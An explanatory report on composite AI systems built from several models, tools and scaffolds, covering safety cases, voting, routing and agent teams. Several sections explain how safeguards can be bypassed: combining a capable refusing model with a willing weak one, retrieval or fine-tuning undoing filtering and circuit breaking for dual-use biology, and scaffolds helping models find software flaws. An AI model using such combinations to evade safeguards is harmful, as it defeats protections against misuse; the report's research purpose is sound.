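# Composite AI systems built from individually weak or safe models

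## What is a composite AI system, and what makes its parts weak or safe?

A composite AI system is software that combines several AI models, or several calls to one model, often with tools such as a search engine. Many familiar AI products fit this description. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

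Researchers often call these "compound AI systems", a term from a 2024 post by Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives their definition as systems that tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components, and notes that people use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent systems" and "language model programs". *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that the system be intended for tasks a language model can't do alone. The wider definition is more useful here because the question is whether a combination can do more than its parts.

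### Models, systems and what lies between them

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and its behaviour depends on numbers (weights) set by training. An AI system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the same distinction in Recital 97, which says that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The distinction matters because laws of this type give different duties to model providers and system providers, which is why *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviews definitions of the two terms.

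The same ability can come from a composite system or a single model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a machine that has to detect objects using several sensors. Engineers can train one network per sensor and combine the predictions, or train a single network that takes in all the signals at once. For this task, the two designs can be direct substitutes.

A scaffold is the code around a model that turns it into a working system by planning steps, calling tools, keeping memory and checking results. Some researchers call it a "harness", and some count the tools as part of it. A tool is a program, such as a calculator or a web browser, that the model can run through the scaffold. Retrieval means fetching text from an outside source, such as the web or a company's database, and adding it to the model's input while the model is working.

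An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes its basic loop. The model reads everything in its context and requests a program, a computing device runs the program, and the scaffold appends the output to the context. The loop repeats until the model ends it. EU law does not define "agent", but the European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

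Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation used to run the model after training. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but inference compute grows with every call, and a composite system may make hundreds of calls to answer one question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the compute thresholds in current rules count only training compute.

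### Four kinds of composition

Lee and colleagues represent a composite system as a directed graph. Each node performs one operation, such as a model call, a retrieval step or a tool call, which turns an input X into an output Y = f(X; Θ). Edges carry that output to other nodes. An edge can switch on or off depending on the user's query and the outputs of earlier nodes, so different queries may take different routes through the graph. The parameters Θ include both numbers, such as a model's weights, and text, such as its prompt. An engineer can therefore change what the system does by rewriting a prompt or redrawing an edge, without changing any weights.

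The simplest graph uses one model many times. The scaffold may send the model the same question repeatedly and compare the answers, or give it a different role in each call, such as drafting in one and checking for mistakes in another. All the calls use the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge.

A system can also combine different models. A language model may write a description that an image model turns into a picture, or a small, cheap model may handle easy requests and pass the hard ones to a larger model. These models can differ in their knowledge, in what they can produce and in what they refuse to do.

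Tools and retrieval give a model abilities it could not gain by rereading its own output. Lee and colleagues' examples include a 2024 system in which a language model worked on Olympiad-level mathematics problems with a symbolic solver, a program that derives consequences by fixed logical rules. Most agents are of this kind, though real systems mix all three kinds freely.

Finally, developers can make a new model from existing ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, with little or no further training. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" so that the student acquires similar abilities. Distillation can take very little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading ones.

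All three methods end in a single set of weights. The resulting derivative model needs no scaffold, and its user may not know that several models went into it. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* excludes fine-tuning on its own from compound systems because it refines the model without connecting it to anything else. The law also treats derivative models separately. Recital 97 of the AI Act refers to models that people modify or fine-tune "into new models", so the legal question is who counts as the provider of the new model and what obligations that provider has. In an assembled system, the models may be exactly as their makers released them, and the question is who is responsible for the system as a whole.

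### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an AI research assistant which of a country's twenty largest cities deviated most from its thirty-year average rainfall last year. The assistant consists of a small language model, a search engine, a code runner (a program that runs other programs and returns their output) and a scaffold.

No part can answer the question alone. The model's training ended before last year's figures came out, and it makes mistakes in long arithmetic. The search engine can find the weather service's tables but cannot compare the cities. The code runner calculates exactly, but only when given a program.

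When the parts are combined, the model turns the question into search terms, the search engine returns the tables, and the scaffold puts a sample of them into the model's input. The model writes a short program to calculate the averages from 7,200 monthly figures (twenty cities, thirty years, twelve months) and compare them with last year's totals. The program crashes on a missing value. The scaffold sends the error message back, the model corrects the program, and the code runner returns a city and a percentage. The model then writes a sentence giving both, with a link to the source.

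The model can read a table and write code, the search engine can find recent pages, and the code runner can do exact arithmetic. None of them alone can answer the question or recover from the crash. Recovery requires the code runner to produce the error, the scaffold to return it and the model to interpret it. Building the assistant did not change the model's weights, so a test of the model alone would give the same score before and after.

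### Two reasons to pass a safety check

A model is weak at a task if it cannot do the task by itself, whether or not it would refuse. The small model above, for example, is weak at comparing rainfall but good at reading tables. A model is safe if it passes a safety check by itself, either because it cannot do the harmful task or because it refuses to.

In safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, the claim that a model cannot do harm is called an "inability argument". *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a standard way to make this argument. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists ways in which users or AI systems could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans either. Finally, it shows that the system fails the tasks even after being fine-tuned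 to pass them. The claim covers "any realistic setting", which, read strictly, includes settings where the model can use a search engine or a second model. Testing the model alone does not establish this, even with thorough fine-tuning.

Refusing to cause harm needs different evidence from being unable to cause it, yet some frameworks group the two together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes among its examples of an "intrinsic" argument both a system that could not cause serious harm however anyone modified it and a system whose training makes it refuse. Grouping them may matter little for one model in isolation, since neither system produces the harmful output, but it hides the difference that matters most when models are combined.

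| | Refuses the harmful request | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Can do the task** | Passes: has the ability and withholds it | Fails |
| **Cannot do the task** | Passes on both counts | Passes: willing, but lacks the ability |

A model from the top left of the table and one from the bottom right each pass the check, but together they have both the ability and the willingness to do the task, which is the combination the check was meant to exclude. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found this pattern when they tested models one at a time on a harmful coding task. The most capable models nearly always refused, and most of the weaker ones nearly always responded but often could not do the work.

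Each pass depends on a condition that another component can remove. A model that refuses harmful requests must first recognise them as harmful, and it can still use the same ability on requests that look ordinary. A model that lacks an ability remains limited only as long as nothing else supplies what it lacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed this second condition failing in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models from scratch on data that excluded text on dual-use biology, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The models still lacked the knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it, a much better result than earlier safeguards achieved. But they could use such information when it appeared in their input, as it would if a search tool fetched it.

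The mixed pair is the clearest case, but not the only one. Two models that both lack the ability may be missing different parts of it. Both axes of the table are matters of degree, since a model may succeed one time in ten or refuse nine times in ten.

The balance between the two reasons is likely to shift as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, but that inability is unlikely to remain the main focus in the long run. A more capable model has to pass more of its checks by refusing or through outside controls, and it brings more ability to any combination that includes it.

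### When does a property of the parts carry over?

Some properties of the components carry over to the composite system. For example, if no component has an internet connection, linking the components to one another does not create one. Safety, meaning the inability to reach a forbidden result, does not always carry over. Spera (2026) gives a proof with three elements in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

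Spera represents a system as a set of capabilities together with rules of the form "if all of these are present, that one becomes available". The closure of a set is everything it can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Suppose there are two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and one forbidden capability, f, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe because each reaches only itself, but their union reaches f. If every rule had just one precondition, the union would reach only what the two sets already reached separately, so two safe sets would always make a safe one.

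The mathematics is old, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians knew it in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied how attackers combine permissions that look harmless. Spera also measured how often rules of this type appear in ordinary AI systems. Of 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several prerequisites at once. The tasks were everyday ones, so the figure shows that the structure is common, not how often it leads to harm. Spera has a commercial interest, since a provisional patent covers the method.

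In this framework, safety does carry over from a set of capabilities to its subsets, because removing a capability cannot expand what the others can reach. This does not always hold for real systems, because some of their components are safeguards. For example, a system that is safe with a filter that blocks harmful outputs may be unsafe without it.

Franco and Gershenson raise a separate difficulty, that knowing the parts may not be enough to predict the whole. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program p on its input and, if p ever finishes, requests a dangerous program q. The agent behaves safely only on inputs for which p runs forever. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish (Turing's halting problem), so no general method can sort this agent's safe inputs from its unsafe ones. Limiting memory and running time makes the problem solvable in principle,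 but it remains intractable in the worst case. The proof rules out a universal checker, but it concerns agents built to be hard to predict, with the dangerous request written in from the start, so it leaves open how predictable ordinary agents are.

Whether findings about a bare model hold for an ordinary agent built on it is an empirical question. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers who question a bare model and draw conclusions about such agents rely on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, which it calls "scaffold-generalization". The inference is sound only if behaviour stays the same when the model's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly warns that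 results for systems with scaffolds, tools and memory may depend substantially on the configuration. It recommends that evaluators record the system version, the environment, the task, the method of elicitation (how they tried to bring out the system's full capabilities) and the assumptions linking their observations to a risk.

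## How can many unreliable calls to a model produce a reliable result?

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question may get a right answer on one call and a wrong one on the next. A scaffold can use this variation by calling the model until an answer passes a check, or by taking a vote among several calls at each step of a long task. If several models are available, the scaffold can also route each part of a task to the model that does it best. Checking requires a way to recognise a right answer, voting requires that the calls don't all make the same errors, and routing requires a task that divides into parts.

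### Repeated sampling with a checker

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is about 92% with 50 attempts and 99% with 90. If p is only 1%, reaching 99% takes 459 attempts, and if p is zero, more attempts don't help.

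The system still needs a way to pick out the right answer from dozens of wrong ones. Proof checkers do this for formal mathematics, and test suites do it for software. An imperfect checker limits the system's accuracy, however many attempts the model makes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). When p is 5%, the final accuracy is 84% with a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, but 34% with one that accepts 10%.

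In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of this method. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a fault as fixed if any attempt succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used two stronger models, fixed 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o (29.6% against 24.0%), at under a third of the price.

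These models are now far out of date, but their results also show where the simple formula goes wrong. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but the chances varied widely between faults. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) corrects the formula by applying it to each problem separately and then averaging the results. As the number of attempts grows, this average approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance at all. An average chance of 5% per attempt might mean 10% on half the problems and none on the rest, in which case 50 attempts solve about 50% of all the problems, rather than the 92% that the simple formula predicts. Brown and colleagues found an extreme case in the Pythia models, which solved no problems from one programming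 contest set even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Most of the gain from repeated attempts disappears without a reliable way to check the answers. Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems after 100 attempts, and for 98.4% after 10,000. When they had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Software tests can check code, but for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems they gave inconsistent results on the same code. The same tests also selected the attempt and determined whether it counted as a success, so the 56% applies to a developer who already has a full set of tests.

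### Chains of steps and votes

Long tasks are hard to complete reliably because a single wrong step can spoil the result. If a task has s steps that must all be right, and each is right with independent probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^s. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time.

If the scaffold instead makes three independent calls at each step and takes the majority answer, the step is right if at least two calls are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 99.97%. The chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 97% of the time, using three times as many calls.

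Voting doesn't require a checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model chooses the right one of two options only 40% of the time, taking the majority answer from three calls lowers that to 35%.

Voting also requires the calls' errors to be independent. If the three calls always make the same mistakes, the vote changes nothing, so each step stays at 99% and the chain at 37%. Even partly shared errors lower the chain's success rate considerably. If the three calls repeat one another at a randomly chosen tenth of the steps and are independent at the rest, the rate falls from 97% to 88%. If they repeat one another at half the steps, it falls to 60%.

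*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) expresses the same idea as a formula. Taking m samples multiplies a model's error rate e by a factor between 1, if the errors are fully shared, and e^(m−1), if they are independent. The second limit seems too optimistic for a majority vote, because it gives a combined error rate of e^m, which is the chance that every call fails. For three independent calls with 1% error rates, that chance is one in a million, but a majority fails about three times in ten thousand.

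### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting much further. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Leading models working alone had started to fail at around six disks.

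The scaffold gave each move to a separate call. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the scaffold kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting all s moves right. At 99% accuracy per call, a lead of three votes gives a 36% chance of a million perfect moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead.

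The model, GPT-4.1-mini, was small and cheap but got more than 99% of individual moves right, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system made every move correctly. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), since these were signs of confused reasoning. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some shared errors remained, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

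The puzzle suits the method unusually well. It has an obvious division into steps, the steps are nearly alike, and a short prompt can hold everything a step requires. Correct answers to a step match exactly, so votes are easy to count. The researchers also supplied the strategy, because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than devise one. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle too. Most long tasks lack several of these features. Writing a legal brief, for example, has no fixed list of steps, and two good paragraphs rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers when models also choose how to divide the task, but they leave open how many important problems can be broken down in this way.

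### How independent are the errors?

Single models are now very accurate on easy tasks, but not perfectly consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if a model got all four variants right on all four tries, those models' average fell to 85.8%. These figures probably understate reliability on everyday easy questions, because the paper kept only seed questions that at least one recent model had got wrong.

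The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen (four tries at each of four variants) would be right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, which helps a model's consistency score but makes voting less useful. In every group, though, the best five models could produce right answers within four tries, so a good checker could have supplied much of the consistency they lacked.

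Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how correlated errors affect voting. If the errors of N calls have an average correlation ρ, the calls are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. They tested 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The correlation between answers from the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 calls were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. Increasing the number of calls from one to 30 raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 to 1.3 points between two calls and 30.

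Most of these models had to answer before giving any reasoning, which limited what voting could do. The two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points with 30 voters. Letting the models see one another's answers and revise their own helped much more, raising accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 34% to 62%. The gain was almost the same with one peer as with 29, so it probably came mostly from the chance to reason further. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this kind of extra work sequential and the drawing of separate answers parallel.

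These findings are compatible with the million-move run. GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes on the puzzle were mostly random slips. In two runs over the same 10,000 positions, it never got the same position wrong twice. Voting removes slips like these, but if a model has a fact wrong or consistently misreads a question, a vote among its own answers will confirm the mistake.

Using different models makes errors less correlated, but the models still share many of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least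 one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer, so using better models may not make errors more independent. Mixing models helps when some estimate too high and others too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the numerical estimates of five models from different developers and got a typical error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, against 1.80 for the best of the five alone. But on questions with a single right answer, their best mixed team scored 83.2%, below the 86.8% of its strongest member, because an equal vote let weaker models overrule a better one.

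### Sending each part to the model that does it best

Routing avoids this by choosing a model for each part of a task instead of counting votes. Suppose half the parts are calculations and half are translations. Model A gets 90% of the calculations and 60% of the translations right, and model B does the reverse. Each model alone averages 75%. A perfect router gets 90%, one that picks the better model four times in five gets 84%, and one that picks at random gets 75%. So the gain depends on how much the models' strengths differ and how often the router picks the better one.

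*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) describes a system of three 8-billion-parameter models and an orchestrator, a component that learns which of them to call. Early in training, the system did worse than its best member on all three benchmarks. By the end, it scored 82.7% against the best member's 78.2% on general knowledge, 94.0% against 90.0% on grade-school mathematics, and 88.4% against 72.4% on programming.

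Dividing a question into parts can reveal strengths that overall scores don't show. For example, a model that is second-best overall may still be the best at reading a chart. In *SciOrch* (2026), an orchestrator assigned pieces of scientific questions to several large models. In three of nine disciplines, the model it called most was not the one with the best score on whole questions. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of orchestrators that call a pool of other companies' and developers' models but give users a single model interface, so that the system looks like an ordinary model.

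Routers still miss many questions that at least one of their models can answer. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), at least one of 17 models was right on 95.1% of the questions in a test about images, while the best single model scored 86.3% and a weighted vote 86.7%. Closing most of that gap would require a router to choose the right model for each question, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question.

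### Can a team of small models match a large one?

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of small models can beat a larger one on some tasks. The team consisted of copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One copy planned the work, and the others searched the web, ran code or read files. The larger model was a single Qwen3-32B, four times the size of Qwen3-8B, with the same tools. Both the team and the single model planned with explicit reasoning.

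| Benchmark | Team of 8B models | One 8B model with tools | One 32B model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 55.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 58.6% | 45.5% | 60.1% |
| Multi-step retrieval (MuSiQue) | 14.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

The team won clearly on one benchmark, tied on another and lost on three, two of them narrowly. Dividing the work added little on GAIA and MuSiQue, where the team barely beat one small model with the same tools, but it added 13 to 15 points on mathematics and science. The planner mattered most. Replacing the 8B helpers with 1.7B ones left the GAIA score at 23.0%, and using 32B helpers raised it only to 23.6%. So a composite system may need only one fairly capable part, the planner.

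*Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) found that among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, single agents with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams of agents added overhead for limited gains.

### When more agents do worse

Teams of agents often look better than single agents because they use more computation. A pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic makes two or three calls where a single agent makes one. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave both the same total number of calls during prompt optimisation, and the team's advantage disappeared.

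*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, running each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team. Teams and single agents had the same tools and matched computing budgets. In one kind of team the agents worked separately, in another they had a central coordinator, in a third they discussed the task as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with discussion. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

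| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). They did best in financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third assessed its operations, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. They did worst in the planning game, where each action changed what was possible next. To craft an item, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the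 third job needed an agent. The messages between them used up the budget for reasoning.

Agents working separately produced the worst results in the game, but those results are weak evidence about voting because the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or counting votes.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. The threshold is a rough guide at best. On office tasks, the best team outperformed a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time, while on command-line tasks, teams barely improved on a single agent's 34%. The statistical model behind the threshold explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results, though it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. Two of the benchmarks,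 on software and command-line work, used only 20 problems per configuration. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their successors exceed 45% on many more tasks. If the pattern holds, teams will be most useful on the hardest tasks that can still be divided cleanly, where even the best single model usually fails.

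## What do tools, retrieval and scaffolds add to a model that has not changed?

Sampling and voting get more out of abilities a model already has. Tools, retrieval and scaffolds can also supply what it lacks, such as facts it never learned, exact calculation, and memory that lasts beyond one call, all without changing its weights. Ansari argues that an agent's capability lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. Testing that claim requires running the same model with and without these additions, and few of the best-known results come from a clean comparison of this kind.

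### One run of a scaffold

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a calendar program that rejects 29 February in leap years. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a list of available tools and an instruction to write a plan. The model returns a plan to find the function that checks dates, write a test that reproduces the fault, correct the function and run all the tests. Without a scaffold, the model would have to propose a correction before seeing any code.

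The first step requires searching the program's files. The model requests a search, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result, so the model can work from the current code rather than from what it learned in training.

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to resend everything that still matters. The record of a long job soon exceeds the maximum input length, so the scaffold saves the plan, the changes and the failed attempts in a file or database and resends only what the next step requires.

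The scaffold then tests the corrected function. A model that rereads its own code often misses its mistakes, but running tests can expose them. Suppose the function now accepts 29 February 1900, although 1900 was not a leap year. A test fails, the scaffold returns the error, and the model tries again. Unlike an independent sample, the second attempt starts with information about why the first one failed. The loop ends when the tests pass or the agent reaches its limit on time or money.

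Each part can fail in its own way. A bad plan sends the agent to the wrong files, and a poor summary can drop a detail the agent needs. Tests catch only the faults they cover, so if no test covers the year 1900, the agent stops early with a wrong answer.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Techniques like these are hard to compare because each one improves different tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model of the same family would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

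They ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used rarely allowed an exact figure. Often they could only set a lower bound, by finding a larger model that the improved one had beaten. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

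| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per use (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on three kinds of test | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text | over 43 on one dataset, less on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
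| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on one programming test | none | about 80 |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on one mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |

Only the rows with no one-time cost describe a model used as its developer trained it. The others include a very small amount of fine-tuning or the training of a separate checker. The cost per use matters more to a company with millions of users, which pays the multiple on every request, than to someone who needs a single result and can easily afford 80 times the price of one answer.

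These figures come from models of the GPT-3 era and are now dated. Many current models reason step by step without being asked, so asking them to do so should add less. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. They left open how far the gains add up when developers combine techniques, and noted that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of a gain on other tasks. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation, whereas more training tends to help with both.

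Extra computation does not always make up for a weaker model. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model at medium effort beat every other model, whatever effort level the others used, on FrontierCode, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks. Effort settings control how much work a model does on a task, not which tools it has, so this is only indirect evidence about scaffolds.

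### Retrieval can return what training left out

Retrieval lets a model use facts it never learned, such as last year's rainfall. This is useful, but it becomes a problem when a developer has left the knowledge out on purpose.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the 6.9-billion-parameter models they had trained without dual-use biology. The stricter of their two filters removed between 8% and 10% of the training documents. For the retrieval test, they had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered them "closed-book", with no help, and "open-book", with the relevant passage in its input. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did models trained on unfiltered data.

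A second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped. It is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, and models that had undergone it struggled to answer even when given the passage. But fine-tuning easily undoes circuit breaking, and filtering, which withstands fine-tuning, fails against retrieval. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and open-book access together.

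O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool as the model could read the passage directly, so the model would probably add little. That is convincing for their test, where the researchers supplied the right passage and a non-expert needed only to read it. It is less convincing for work that requires someone to find dozens of papers, reconcile them and apply them to a new case. A model could save much more effort there, though the test did not measure this.

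The same property can be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could connect a filtered model to a specialist database only for trusted users, such as vetted biologists. This depends on the developer controlling the scaffold, because anyone can connect a model with public weights to any source.

### Can small models find the same software flaws as frontier models?

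In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Within days, Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing such flaws. He concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system rather than the model.

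AISLE gave eight models the function that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Their results differed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code robust.

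AISLE had already picked out the flawed function for the models, explained where its input came from, and in some prompts hinted at what to consider. Each model then answered in a single call, without tools. The test therefore had no working scaffold, and people who knew where the flaw was did that part of the job. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cites an analysis of a smaller model and similarly describes the model as just as good but needing "more scaffolding from the prompter". Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search, but he argues that a well-designed scaffold would produce the same narrow context by itself.

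Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) comes closer to testing that argument. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, so it too has a commercial interest, but it is independent of AISLE and Anthropic. It gave five models a plain request to find the vulnerability, first with the whole file and then with only the flawed function, and ran each test eight times. The table counts the runs in which a model named the right function as its main finding and explained a substantial part of how the flaw worked.

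| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | at least 7 of 8 |

Narrowing the input raised these four models' successes from 2 in 32 runs to 22 on the FreeBSD flaw, and from 1 to at least 21 on the OpenBSD flaw. The weights did not change, so the gain measures how much a scaffold can add by narrowing the input. The counts exclude some partial successes. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of its whole-file runs, but only after naming a wrong one first. Gemini recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time it saw the function alone, but did not explain the mechanism. The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, is harder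 to score. Semgrep's text and tables are inconsistent about its FreeBSD results, and on OpenBSD R1 described the fault correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

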